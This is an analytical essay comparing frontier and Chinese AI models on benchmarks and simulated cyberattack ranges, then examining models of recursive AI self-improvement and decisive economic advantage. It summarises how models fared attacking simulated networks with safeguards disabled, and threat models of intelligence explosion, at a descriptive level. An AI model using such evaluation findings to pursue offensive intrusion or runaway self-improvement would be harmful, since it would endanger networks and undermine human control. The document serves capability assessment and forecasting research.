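The SMT ratio is sensitive to small changes in the scores. The scores of 99% and 96% are rounded to the nearest percent, which alone allows a ratio between 2.4 and 9.4. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of another Chinese model, gives the two scores as 98.7% and 95.7%, which lowers the ratio to 3.4. The test has only 58 problems, so the models differed by fewer than two of them on average. Given the standard errors that CAISI reports, the ratio could be from about 1, which would mean no difference, to about 12. CAISI also found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without a set of instructions that Z.ai supplies, so the wording of a prompt can change a score by more than the gap between the two models.

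The security result is more reliable because the test has 285 tasks and the gap is 39 points, although CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the tasks.

Averaging over a test's tasks also makes the ratios too small. CAISI's overall gap of 460 points means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a typical task, which is more than any ratio in the table. Suppose both models almost always solve half the tasks in a test. On the other half, the leader succeeds 80% of the time and the follower 22%, an odds ratio of 14. Their scores on the whole test are 90% and 61%, which gives an odds ratio of only 5.8. How much a test shrinks the ratio depends on its mix of easy and hard tasks.

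Faulty tasks, such as those OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Verified, have a similar effect. If a tenth of that test's problems were impossible to pass with a correct solution, GPT-5.5 would have solved 90% of the rest and V4 Pro 82%, and the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 1.9. The ratios can therefore show that two models scoring 96% and 99% may not be equally capable, but they are too rough to rank the domains precisely.

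### The same gaps inside one company

In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller and cheaper model from OpenAI, fell short of GPT-5.5 in nearly the same areas as DeepSeek's V4 Pro. This suggests that V4 Pro's uneven results don't simply reflect DeepSeek being good at mathematics and neglecting computer security. GPT-5.4 mini's overall level was close to V4 Pro's, at 749 points. It scored 32% on the security test, 41% on PortBench, 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 74% on a science test where V4 Pro also scored 74%. V4 Pro did better in mathematics, by three to seven points.

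Most of the unevenness would therefore appear in a comparison of GPT-5.5 with any developer's model of V4 Pro's general level. A middling model can already do most school mathematics and answer most science questions, but it cannot yet do most difficult security tasks or rewrite a whole program.

The pattern is at least a year old. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model scored 93% on SMT, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but only 40% on Cybench, a security test, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

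The leading American developers also differ most in security, but which one leads depends on the test. In CAISI's July results, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, a security test based on a web browser, and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, GPT-5.5 led 70.5% to 65.6%. On PortBench they were almost level, at 78% and 80%. GLM-5.2 scored far below both on all three tests. It scored higher than Mythos Preview on SMT, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

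### Completing a simulated attack

Most benchmark tasks are short, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps that build on one another, and the institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven. If K3 and the model that succeeded seven times had been equally reliable, K3 would have had at most one of their eight combined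 successes only about 1% of the time.

These figures roughly fit a model in which errors at each step are independent. Under that model, a system that completes all 32 steps 70% of the time makes a fatal error on about 1.1% of steps and gets through about 27 steps on average. A system that completes them 10% of the time makes a fatal error on about 6.9% of steps and gets through about 12. K3's actual average of 17 suggests that its failures cluster at a few hard steps.

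On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit on each of its 41 tasks, K3 scored 32% and the leading American models averaged 76%. The American models reached the benchmark's most serious level on an average of 20 tasks, and K3 reached it on none.

The network in The Last Ones is weakly protected and has no defenders. It was deliberately built with a path to the goal, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms.

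### How long the first to finish stayed ahead

Several models have now completed The Last Ones, a UK AISI attack simulation, and their dates show how long the first developer's lead lasted. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's attack simulations, after an earlier evaluation had shown a jump in ability from Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* dates both models' gains to April 2026, so the first developer was alone past this threshold for a few weeks at most. K3, from a Chinese developer, followed in July, about three months later.

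K3 was still much less reliable, but how much this matters depends on the consequences of failure. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. Attempts with open-weight models can be very cheap. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run on the range cost $1.19 with V4 Pro and $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But repetition would not help a model that keeps stalling at the same step, as GLM-5.2 tended to do around step 11. A real organisation might also notice the early failures.

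By December the institute had a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a well-protected company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in every finished run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. All three models come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show how long its rivals will need to complete the range. But it shows the lead moving to a harder task once the old one no longer separates the best models.

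Success rates on the new range also don't distinguish the two Astra models, but their run times do. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, about a third of the time, and cost $168. In a real contest, that difference in speed could matter as much as whether a model succeeds.

The institute advises caution because it switched off the models' safeguards, the company's network was small and nobody was watching it, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but said it does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

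### Lags from two months to eight

Evaluators estimate a follower's lag as the time since a leading model first reached the follower's current level. Their estimates range from two to eight months.

To estimate how far open-weight models lag, UK AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and ten runs on a range called The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the range it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and more than seven on the range. Overall, the institute estimates a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks a particular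 skill or cannot keep a long plan going.

Epoch AI measures general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On this index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, compared with three months in Epoch AI's earlier calculation. The lag is again longer for security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch's separate index of security skills, where the best open-weight model is Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

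A model's measured lag can depend on the index used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis and matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. CAISI matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

| Evaluator | Follower | Domain | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, using the benchmarks DeepSeek reported | V4 Pro | General | About 2 |
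| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | General | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Security | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Security | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Security | 6 to 7 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | General | About 8 |

A lag measured this way is backward-looking and may understate how long the follower needs to catch up. Epoch's average lag of four months corresponds to a gap of eight index points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The estimates for single models are also uncertain. Epoch scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, with a range of 148 to 159 that includes its estimate of 158.2 for GPT-5.5.

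All the models that have led Epoch AI's index since 2023 are American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The American companies have been much closer to one another. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The leading developer can therefore expect an American rival to overtake it long before a Chinese one does.

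### Test contamination and the choice of tests

A model that saw a test's questions during training can score well without having the skill. This is called contamination, and it would make followers look closer to the leaders on public tests than they really are. V4 Pro's results somewhat support this explanation. It scored close to GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified but far behind it on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, the two tests whose tasks CAISI considers uncontaminated.

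PortBench is secret, but it also differs from SWE-Bench Verified in requiring a whole program instead of a repair. GPT-5.4 mini dropped by 32 points between the two tests, and V4 Pro by 30. The largest gap in the table is on the security test, which is public, so contamination cannot explain that gap either. Contamination may partly explain why the models score so closely on SWE-Bench Verified, but the longer and harder tasks would probably separate them anyway.

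The choice of benchmarks has a clearer effect. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI fixed its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have selected them based on V4 Pro's scores. But CAISI also chose to give security as much weight as mathematics, which counts against a model that is weak in security.

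Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model at the time, on 12. One could argue from these results that K3 had caught up with OpenAI but not with Anthropic.

The evaluators also disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the gap is widening according to CAISI but fairly steady on the Artificial Analysis index, and suggests that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. By autumn, indexes from outside government were also giving conflicting results. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence in which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench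 benchmark and the leading Anthropic model scored 83.4. In late November, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index had 47 points and the best American one had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, so V4.1 Flash had at most 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' scores, but this can explain only part of the 18-point gap.

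### Distillation and computing power

Followers may also be closest in the domains where they can learn from a leader's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* proposes that Moonshot trained K3 largely on the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced help with computer attacks, so those answers would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but few of the skills that ExploitBench measures. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable in this way. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September three American security agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese developers in general. Several leading Chinese laboratories reject the accusation.

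If distillation were the main cause, Chinese models should be further behind in security than in general ability. V4 Pro and K3 fit this pattern, but GLM-5.2 does not: CAISI puts it about six months behind overall and only four in security. A weaker model can also have the same profile without foreign copying, as GPT-5.4 mini does, although OpenAI may have trained that model on answers from its own larger models.

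A November test of security skills points the other way from K3's results. The Israeli company A Security built new practice websites, so no model could have trained on them, and planted 14 flaws in each. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86%, the same share as the best of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The gap between 93% and 86% is one flaw out of 14, and no Anthropic model took part. A Security's software also did much of the planning by dividing the search among four AI agents and giving them a list of 100 leads. This fits UK AISI's finding that open-weight models are closer to the leaders on short tasks than on long ones. It also suggests that good software around a model can make up for part of a lag.

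Computing power is the other main explanation. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's biggest shortage is of advanced chips and memory, and that its plentiful electricity cannot replace them. She cites an estimate by the research company SemiAnalysis that the share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing used for *post-training* rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026. In post-training, a model that has already learned from general text practises particular skills. Developers can all train on much the same internet text, but practice on long tasks needs specialised data as well as chips, and Chinese laboratories have less of both. That would explain why they trail most in security and long software tasks.

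The lag shrank until the middle of 2026, according to UK AISI, even though the United States was already restricting chip exports. Tom's Hardware reports that it may now be growing again, to as much as nine months. American officials have tightened the rules on renting chips in other Asian countries, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases as a result. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. Both changes came at about the same time, so the total lag cannot show which matters more, but a breakdown by domain might. The lag should grow most in general knowledge and ordinary programming, where American answers were easy to collect, if the defences matter more, and in long tasks if chips do.

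## Whether a lead in AI research feeds on itself

In most industries a company can trail its rival by a few months and still do well. The same delay could matter far more in AI research, because a better AI system, unlike a better battery, may help to design its successor. Hanson's UberTool and Bostrom's crossover both depend on this idea, and it is the main reason people name AI research as the domain where a lead might be decisive by itself.

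Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each later one takes more work. A lead in AI research feeds on itself only if the extra research that better AI can do outweighs this growing difficulty.

### The returns parameter

Davidson and Houlden (2025), of the research group Forethought, express this balance as a single number, r, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Software here means everything that improves AI apart from more computing power, such as algorithms, training data and better ways of using a trained model. It doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when the AI improves by an equally useful amount. Cumulative input is all the research done so far, so 100 people working for two years count the same as 200 people working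 for one.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Each time software doubles, the developer has twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, each doubling of software takes twice as much research as the one before, and twice as many researchers finish it in the same time. If r is 2, the next doubling takes only 1.41 times as much research (2^(1/2)), so it takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much research and twice as long.

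In practice, doubling the number of researchers does not double the pace, since they get in each other's way and have to share the chips. Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a second number, p, between 0 and 1:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The examples above have p = 1. A smaller p makes progress speed up or slow down more gently, but the threshold is always r = 1. When r is above 1, AI could improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, which Davidson and his colleagues call a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

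### Two developers six months apart

Suppose two developers have the same number of chips, and the follower's software improves exactly as the leader's did, six months later. Each developer's software starts at a level of 1 and first doubles after six months. To keep the arithmetic simple, p is 1 and neither developer copies the other.

| Month | Leader, r = 2 | Follower, r = 2 | Leader, r = 1 | Follower, r = 1 | Leader, r = 0.67 | Follower, r = 0.67 |
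|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 18 | 68 | 5.8 | 8 | 4 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The follower is always six months behind. If r is 2, the leader's software level is twice the follower's at month 6 and almost 12 times as high at month 18, because it grows by a larger factor in each half-year than in the one before. If r is 1, the leader's level stays at exactly twice the follower's. If r is 0.67, the ratio shrinks from 2 to 1.5, although the difference between the two levels still grows a little. The ratio is a better guide than the difference because scores on general capability indexes rise by roughly equal steps each time effective compute is multiplied by the same factor.

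With r at 2, the formula has the leader's level reaching infinity shortly after month 20, so there must be some ceiling. Suppose it is 1,000 times the starting level. The leader reaches it just before month 20, when the follower is at about 9.5 times the starting level, more than 100 times lower. The follower catches up six months later. A lead that feeds on itself can therefore become very large and still last only six months. It would decide a contest only if the leader could do something irreversible in that time.

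### How Forethought arrived at 1.2

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of r is 1.2. They start from a measurement and then adjust it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting point: Epoch AI's analysis of the efficiency of training image-recognition systems | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training add further gains | 4 |
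| With a fixed stock of chips, researchers can run fewer new experiments | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, where easy gains are waiting | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves up to 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the starting estimate of r was measured directly, and it comes from a different kind of AI. The first adjustment doubles it, as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the final estimate to about 1, the value at which acceleration stops.

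Because r is uncertain, Davidson and Houlden let it vary between 0.4 and 3.6. Their estimate of a roughly 60% chance that progress accelerates comes directly from their choice of range, which puts r above 1 in 58% of cases.

Their simulation begins when AI has replaced each human researcher in a company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. They assume that software progress then jumps to between 2 and 32 times its recent pace, with a median of 8. In 57% of runs, AI makes at least three years of ordinary progress within one year, and in 18% it makes at least ten.

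Most of this speed comes from the initial jump. They estimate that software had been doubling every three months, so an eightfold jump in pace means a doubling every 11 days. In their model, r falls a little with each doubling, and at the median values it drops below 1 after eight doublings. By then the pace is only about 16% faster than it was just after the jump. The first year brings about 26 doublings, fewer than the 32 that a steady eightfold pace would have given.

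With the same median values, a developer six months behind the leader is two doublings behind while people do the research. By the time the follower automates its own research, the leader has had six months of automated progress and is about 17 doublings ahead. Six months later, the lead has shrunk to about nine doublings, even though r begins above 1, because the leader is running into diminishing returns while the follower is still progressing quickly.

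### Whether scarce computing power holds research back

AI researchers test ideas by running experiments, and experiments need chips. If AI multiplied the research workforce by 900 while the number of chips stayed the same, most of the new researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

Whether an explosion happens can depend on a single number, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Davidson and Houlden assume they replace each other fairly well, with an elasticity of 1. In that case, 30 times as many researchers, each 30 times as fast, speed up software progress about 15 times. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the production function used earlier for factories and intelligence gives a speed-up of less than 2, however many AI researchers there are.

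Nobody has good measurements of whether a lead in AI research feeds on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that one attempt, which used changes in the relative prices of researchers and chips, was inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give teams random amounts of staff and computing power, or at least ask managers how much faster they would work with twice as much of either. Existing surveys ask researchers to imagine similar changes, which few of them can have experienced. One group thought that having a tenth of the computing power would make them 40% slower. Five other researchers, asked how much a workforce like Davidson and Houlden's would speed up AI progress, gave answers ranging from 2 to 20 times.

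There is good reason to think that computing power could limit how far a lead in AI research feeds on itself. By one estimate, only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other work that did not end up in a product. New algorithms may also need large amounts of computing to show their full benefit. Gundlach and other researchers estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. If good algorithms help only at large scale, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would eventually gain nothing from inventing better ones.

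On the other side, better software lets the same chips run more experiments. Davidson and Houlden also argue that the most useful experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Developers have not been able to run more experiments of that size as they added chips, because the training runs grew too, yet progress continued.

The forecasters Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland propose imagining a laboratory with 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. If its progress would be much slower, they reason, then more and faster researchers should speed up progress a lot. But when research inputs are complements, cutting one slows progress more than increasing it by the same factor speeds progress up. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, cutting labour by a factor of 900 makes research about 450 times slower, while increasing it by the same factor makes research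 less than twice as fast.

If the supply of chips limits AI research, the developer with the most chips would lead, and its lead would grow about as fast as it could buy more. American companies would benefit, since they control far more computing power than Chinese ones. But rivals could see the leader's advantage from its data centres and power contracts, and estimate how quickly it was growing.

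### How far software could improve

The ceiling on software matters for a lead because the follower catches up once the leader reaches it. Davidson and Houlden estimate the ceiling by comparing AI with the human brain. They assume that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 over thirty years of learning, and that training the first AI able to automate research will take 10^28. On those figures the AI learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person, though they allow for anything from 100 to a million times.

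The brain is not the limit either. A person takes in perhaps a billion pieces of information in thirty years, which is very few for a network with some 10^14 connections, and spends most of that time on things unrelated to any one skill. Signals in the brain travel slowly, and it cannot copy what one part has learned into another. Davidson and Houlden give each such handicap a range, for example 3 to 100 times for the physical constraints. Multiplying the ranges puts the ceiling between 10^4 and 10^14 times above the brain, but Davidson and Houlden cut the upper end to 10^10 because some handicaps overlap. Including the gap between the first automated researcher and the brain gives 10^6 to 10^16.

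The researchers who estimated the remaining efficiency gains describe parts of their estimates as guesswork, and history gives those estimates little support. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the amount of computing needed to match the language model GPT-2 on its original measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The lowest estimate of the remaining gains is more than a thousand times larger than that.

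Some parts of the software have much less room for improvement. If code already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. Suppose that training has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one almost free but can't improve the other. The total cost halves, and then progress stops. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check results cheaply, as in making a model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. At first, a growth spurt would look the same as rapid improvement that continued for years.

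### What the laboratories measured in 2026

AI developers have begun to publish measures of how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

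The two results are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half the work. The share also doesn't indicate which work AI does. A laboratory could hand over thousands of routine experiments and still depend on a few people to decide what is worth trying.

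OpenAI claimed in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. Ramez Naam read OpenAI's own figures for real research tasks as flat, and asked where the intelligence explosion was. His reading fairly challenges the idea that research is already accelerating. It is weaker as a forecast, because researchers may give harder tasks to better systems, which would keep the success rate level even as the systems improved.

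Cunningham and colleagues collect other measures, and they give very different impressions:

- Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put the gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times.
- In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
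- OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.
- Leading models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but failed most complex debugging tasks.

The number of lines of code is the weakest evidence of progress among these, since a longer program is not necessarily better. People also judge their own speed badly. A 2025 METR trial found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down, though they believed it had sped them up. The decision test is more relevant, because choosing experiments well saves both labour and computing power.

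Even a perfect measure of speed would not show whether there is feedback. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. From this it derives a "reproduction number" which, like Yudkowsky's k, has to exceed 1 for improvements to compound. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for example because a company has bought more chips. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

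### Feedback that is "not currently strong enough"

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his co-authors tried to work out which side of the threshold AI research was on. Under their condition, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

The first is the return to research, which is similar to Davidson's r. Each year, algorithms have become about three times as efficient and research inputs such as staff and chips have tripled, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. The third is how much a better algorithm raises an AI's capability. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew 2.7-fold, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

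The second quantity, how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI gains one point on the index, is the hardest to estimate. With the other two at 1 and 6.5, it has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for the condition to hold. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the condition would have held if switching to it had made Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

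To estimate the real figure, they took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported and assumed that there had been no gain in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, so the gain works out to about 9% a point. They therefore conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough".

Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold gain is probably too high, and it covers only the work that people do, while much of research depends on chips. If the true gain was twofold, the top of METR's survey range, the observed figure falls from 9% to about 4% a point. However, they also cite an estimate that algorithms are improving tenfold a year when every technique is counted. Using that in place of threefold, with research inputs still tripling, raises the return to research to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about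 7%, which the observed 9% would meet. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise, and they think the return has been increasing.

They think a narrow acceleration of AI abilities is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI might improve rapidly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, and much more slowly at the rest. A leader in that position might prove theorems years ahead of its rivals and still be no better at negotiating. They also warn that if a broad acceleration did begin, small differences in technical skill between companies could become large differences in power. On their index, the twelvefold ratio in the example of the two developers would be about 16 points if it were all training efficiency, the same as the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8.

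Forecasters were doubtful even before these calculations. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert put the chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029 at 20%, and the median superforecaster put it at 8%.

### RAND's model of a lasting economic lead

A lead in AI research could also grow through the economy. Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) models a leader and a follower, which may be countries or blocs. It defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead that widens by its own effects until nothing the follower can do restores the balance in time. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it concerns income rather than control.

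The model follows the gap between the two sides in three dimensions: the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Better AI spreads faster, wider use teaches developers how to improve it, and higher income pays for more hardware. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the quality gap changes each year by

λ × (quality gap) + β × (gap in use)

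The gaps are logarithms, so a gap of 0.1 means a lead of about 10%. The rate λ is how fast the quality gap grows or shrinks on its own. If λ is −0.14, the gap halves every five years as the follower catches up. If λ is positive, the gap grows faster the larger it gets, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The parameter β is how much developers learn from wider use.

Small changes in λ have large effects over two decades. Suppose that the leader's AI is 10% better and nothing else in the model affects the lead. If λ is −0.2, the lead shrinks to 0.2% after 20 years. If λ is 0.2, the log gap grows about 55-fold, from 0.1 to 5.5, and the leader's AI is about 235 times better.

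Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, with head starts of 3 to 24 months and with capital that adjusted quickly or slowly. He used a 100-fold income gap by year 20 to mark the extreme cases, in which the gap was also still tending to widen. This would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. His tables add up as follows:

| Result after 20 years | Share of the 4,000 runs |
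|---|---|
| The two sides were converging | 21% |
| The gap was widening but below 100-fold | 28% |
| The gap had reached 100-fold | 51% (2,024 runs) |

In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's. Of the 2,024 runs in the last group, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λ. Self-improving AI may not have been the only cause in these runs, since other feedback could operate alongside it. In the other 82, the leader pulled away by spending its extra income on hardware (80 runs) or by learning from wider use (two runs).

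The timing of a response mattered less than the cause of the gap. In Sytsma's simulations, the follower could respond once the leader's income was five times its own, by restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and slowing its investment in hardware. The strongest response prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of the runs with it. Early action helped somewhat more in the runs with self-improving AI. These took about ten years on average to reach the threshold, which could give a rival time to use military force.

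### What the RAND model assumes

The 51% share depends on the range chosen for λ, so it is not a forecast probability. Sytsma drew λ uniformly at random between −0.30 and 0.50, so about 62% of the draws were positive. Roughly 78% of the runs with a positive λ reached the 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. If the range had been −0.50 to 0.30, no more than about a third of the runs would have reached it. The result depends mostly on whether a lead in AI quality grows by itself, which is an input to the model.

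The upper end of the range comes from Forethought's work on automated AI research. Sytsma assumes that only the leader automates its research and that its software progress then becomes four times as fast. He also assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a gap between the two sides. Multiplying these gives 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. The half and the quarter were chosen for simplicity. The assumption that only the leader automates is hard to reconcile with 2026, when leading American developers were close together and Chinese ones mostly less than a year behind. If a rival automated its research six months later, it would get a similar jump.

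The RAND model also keeps its rates constant for 20 years and has no ceiling, whereas in Davidson and Houlden's model the returns fall as software approaches its ceiling. Sytsma notes that if a follower caught up faster as the gap grew, the gap would be very large but finite instead of unlimited. He also writes that β and the similar parameter for how better AI spreads are "entirely without empirical precedent", and he varies both from 0 to 1.

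The model also assumes that AI can do everything human workers do, although an appendix shows that relaxing this does not necessarily prevent a decisive advantage. It assumes that nobody loses control of their AI and that the two sides form no alliances, and it leaves out politics.

Sytsma leaves open whether an economic lead would become political or military dominance, which would depend on deterrence, institutions and the choices of both sides.
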